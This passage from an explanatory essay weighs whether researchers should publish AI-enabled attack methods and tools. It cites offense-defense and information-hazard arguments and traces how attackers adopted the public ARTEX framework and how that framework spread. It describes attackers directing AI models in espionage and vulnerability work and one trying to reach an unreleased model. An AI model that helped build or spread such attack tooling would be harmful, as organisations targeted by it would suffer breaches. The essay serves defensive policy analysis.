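Security vendors need a working program, not just a description of an attack, to test their products. They can run the program on an isolated machine, see which actions stand out and write a detection for them. Outsiders also need details to check researchers' claims. Critics could discredit the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks because the paper listed the groups included in the count. They could not check Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 in the same way because Anthropic kept its logs private.

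Publicity also makes companies act. A software maker may dismiss a private warning as theoretical, but doing so is harder once its customers have seen the attack work.

Capable attackers may already know the method. APT28, a Russian intelligence group, was using malware that called an AI model two months before ESET found PromptLock, the New York University prototype, so withholding the prototype would not have kept the idea from that group.

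### Reasons to hold back

A working tool usually helps an attacker much more than an idea for an attack does. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the hardest part of GTG-1002's espionage campaign was building the framework that gave Claude its tasks. Ten months after disclosing that campaign, Anthropic reported that public frameworks such as PentAGI "reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them".

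Attackers can use a new tool on the day it appears, while defenders have to hear about it, work out a response and persuade thousands of organisations to adopt it.

Some attacks have no simple fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. A system that screened calls for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's conversations and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

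### Who can use the knowledge first

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing reduces misuse if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Timing also matters, because a defence that arrives after the attacks is less useful.

Publishing an attack method most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it. A state agency that would have discovered it anyway gains little, and a beginner who cannot apply it gains nothing. A more complete release widens the zone, since a paper may help only experienced programmers, while a finished tool also helps people who cannot program. Publication can therefore help many attackers even if the most capable ones already know the method.

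Defenders gain most if the problem is new to them, a fix exists and people can adopt it cheaply. Imagine that attackers would discover a software flaw by themselves in week 20, and that its maker would notice the attacks and fix the flaw by week 30. Customers would be at risk for ten weeks. If a researcher published the flaw, attackers might use it from week 1, but the maker might fix it by week 5, leaving four weeks of risk. (Telling the maker privately first could avoid even those.)

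In a hypothetical case, employers already know about a way of deceiving people but will need until week 60 to counter it, whatever anyone publishes. If attackers would otherwise have mastered it in week 20, giving them a working version in week 1 would lengthen the period of risk from 40 weeks to 59.

Researchers often argue that somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this possibility out of their analysis and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they do not weigh other benefits, such as scientific progress, so a paper could harm security overall and still be worth publishing.

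Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes several ways true information can help an attacker. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as code. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, including the knowledge that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a promising method among the many an attacker could try, even if it is already public. Removing the code from a paper reduces only the data hazard. A press release about ransomware run by a language model still spreads the idea, and a chart that ranks phishing methods by success still shows criminals which to try first.

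### Flaws, deceptions and attack tools

Publishing a software flaw usually helps, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it. A working exploit is riskier to publish than a description, since attackers can use it on anyone who has not updated. In a 2012 study of 18 zero-days, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, found that attacks using them rose by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public. This is good evidence that attackers take advantage of disclosure. But the study covered only flaws that attackers were already using, and it did not separate the effect of published exploit code from that of a written warning.

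AI may make published exploits more useful to attackers, which is a reason to withhold them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection without AI. However, Silvanovich argues that models can work out a flaw from its fix. If attackers can quickly produce their own exploit this way, withholding the researcher's version protects users for less time.

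Some flaws are harder to fix than those in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Building owners could fully fix the weakness only by replacing their master-key systems, which is slow and expensive.

Deception methods are more like the locks than like software. An employer can use the results of the Braunschweig phishing experiment to decide whether to buy phishing-resistant logins, without the program that wrote the emails. A criminal would find the program much more useful than the results. Makers of email filters do need examples of the emails, but researchers can send them privately.

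General attack tools are the hardest case because defenders use them too. A company's security testers can run an AI framework against their own network and repair the weaknesses it finds before a criminal exploits them. But no vendor can issue one fix that protects everyone from such a tool, so each organisation has to find and repair its own.

### How attackers used public frameworks

The best recent evidence on attack tools concerns ARTEX, a free framework published in July 2026 by a developer known as Autumn-27. The user connects a language model and names a target, and AI agents then divide up the work. The developer meant it for authorised testing, but Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports that attackers, most of them criminals or linked to China, were using it within weeks. Talos concludes that the open release and the copies that followed "almost certainly" helped different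 groups adopt the tool.

gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, summarises an FBI notice that dates the attacks to at least August and lists healthcare, energy and defence among the targets. Google's guidance for defenders, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), came out on 30 October. Some security vendors had linked ARTEX to attacks by early October, so their customers may have had protection sooner, but attackers still appear to have had a head start of several weeks.

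Attackers have used other public frameworks. Google reports that a suspected Chinese group used Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Anthropic saw GTG-50020, the criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, run an open-source testing platform against companies' live systems. These cases show that attackers find public frameworks useful, but not that they would have failed without them, since some attackers can build their own, as GTG-1002 did.

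ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Cox (2026) reports in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* that the developer condemned the attacks and announced that ARTEX would become closed source, but that other people were still distributing copies. The security company Intezer counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

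The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but it may not have caused the rise either. The other 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Given the low numbers in August, most of them probably appeared in September and early October, at over 100 a week, so use of ARTEX was already growing quickly. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, and somebody did publish an English translation on the day of the removal. But the FBI and security companies were also publicising ARTEX that autumn, and their warnings may have created an attention hazard too.

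Intezer's count also includes researchers and authorised testers as well as attackers, and it counts a console twice if the console moves to a new address. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes a separate count of more than 1,400 consoles, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. That doesn't establish whether most of the users are attackers.

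The security company ThreatBook withdrew the free version of another framework, CyberStrikeAI, on 26 November because attackers were abusing it. ThreatBook now offers only a closed edition to verified businesses, so the decision may also bring it customers. Independent copies of the free version remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The attackers who used CyberStrikeAI to break into an internet provider have switched to a modified ARTEX, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack* (2026).

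Developers have the most control before the first release, because withdrawing a tool does little once other people have copies. One developer's restraint also achieves little if attackers can switch to a similar tool, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what the whole field should do.

### Demonstrations that never reached a victim

Most published demonstrations seem to have done much less harm than ARTEX. Of the 405 AI-related samples that Unit 42 collected, 393 never appeared on a customer's device in its data. This gives advocates of openness some evidence that criminals rarely use researchers' prototypes, but Unit 42 searched for exact files, so it would have missed an attacker who learned from a demonstration and wrote a new program.

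Many of the demonstrations were also set up to attack only the researcher's own computer or a private network, so a criminal would have had to do more work before using them. ARTEX, however, was ready to use. The lack of victims is therefore better evidence about unfinished prototypes than about finished tools.

Advocates of restraint can argue that the same samples waste defenders' time. Companies repeatedly upload publicly reported samples to test their own defences, so one demonstration can generate many files for analysts to sort through. If an analyst needed two hours to identify each of the 393 samples, one security vendor would spend 786 hours on them, or about 20 working weeks. A large vendor could spare that time, but other vendors may have to repeat the work.

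### Releasing part of a demonstration

Researchers can publish measurements without the prompts or code. Withholding them mainly hinders less skilled attackers. It also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment exactly, so they have to take more of the result on trust. A conference could reduce this reliance on trust by asking an independent reviewer to run the code privately.

Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare, but only until someone else builds the same thing. In February 2019 OpenAI postponed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version to show that a malicious actor could also replicate the model.

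Another option is to share the program only with vetted researchers, much as AI companies restrict some models to approved defenders. University of Washington researchers did this by email for several months with Grover, a model that writes fake news, before releasing the full model to everyone. Vetting can exclude capable people who lack credentials or contacts, and one leak can defeat it. If 100 people receive a program and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

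Releasing detection rules before the program helps protect people by the time attackers get it, but rules that recognise particular files or server addresses may soon stop working. For example, ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and need not leave a copy of itself on the victim's device. The Hacker News cites research by the security company ReversingLabs, which found that ARTEX's agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Rules based on behaviour should last longer. However, attackers can learn from a public detector what it misses, so researchers may do better to give the rules to security vendors privately.

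Researchers can keep most of the defensive benefit of publishing a deception method by releasing the measurements and sending examples privately to filter makers. Vetted access seems the best compromise for a powerful attack tool, though small organisations without professional testers would lose the chance to examine their own networks with it.

### Evidence that could change minds

An experiment could show how much published exploits help attackers. After a software maker releases a fix, the organisation that found the flaw could publish its exploit after either 30 or 90 days, chosen at random. If attackers exploited both groups of flaws equally often, there would be less reason to insist on the longer wait. If earlier publication led to many more attacks, advocates of openness would need to show that the benefit to defenders outweighed the harm.

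The experiment would have to be large because attackers exploit few flaws, only about 0.7% of those in Patrick Garrity's sample. Researchers would need about 3,300 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Anthropic knew of only 629 fixes in open-source projects by November, so several organisations would probably have to pool their findings.

For attack tools, investigators could record whether each intruder used a public framework and whether they had managed similar break-ins before its release. If many of those who used one were new to such attacks, advocates of openness should become more cautious. Advocates of restraint should reconsider if most were already capable, or if authorised testers had used the frameworks to fix many more weaknesses than attackers had exploited.

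Filter makers could test the case for publishing complete phishing programs. They could train one filter only on emails a program had written and another with access to the program also, then compare how many new phishing emails each caught. If the second filter did no better, filter makers would have little need for the program.
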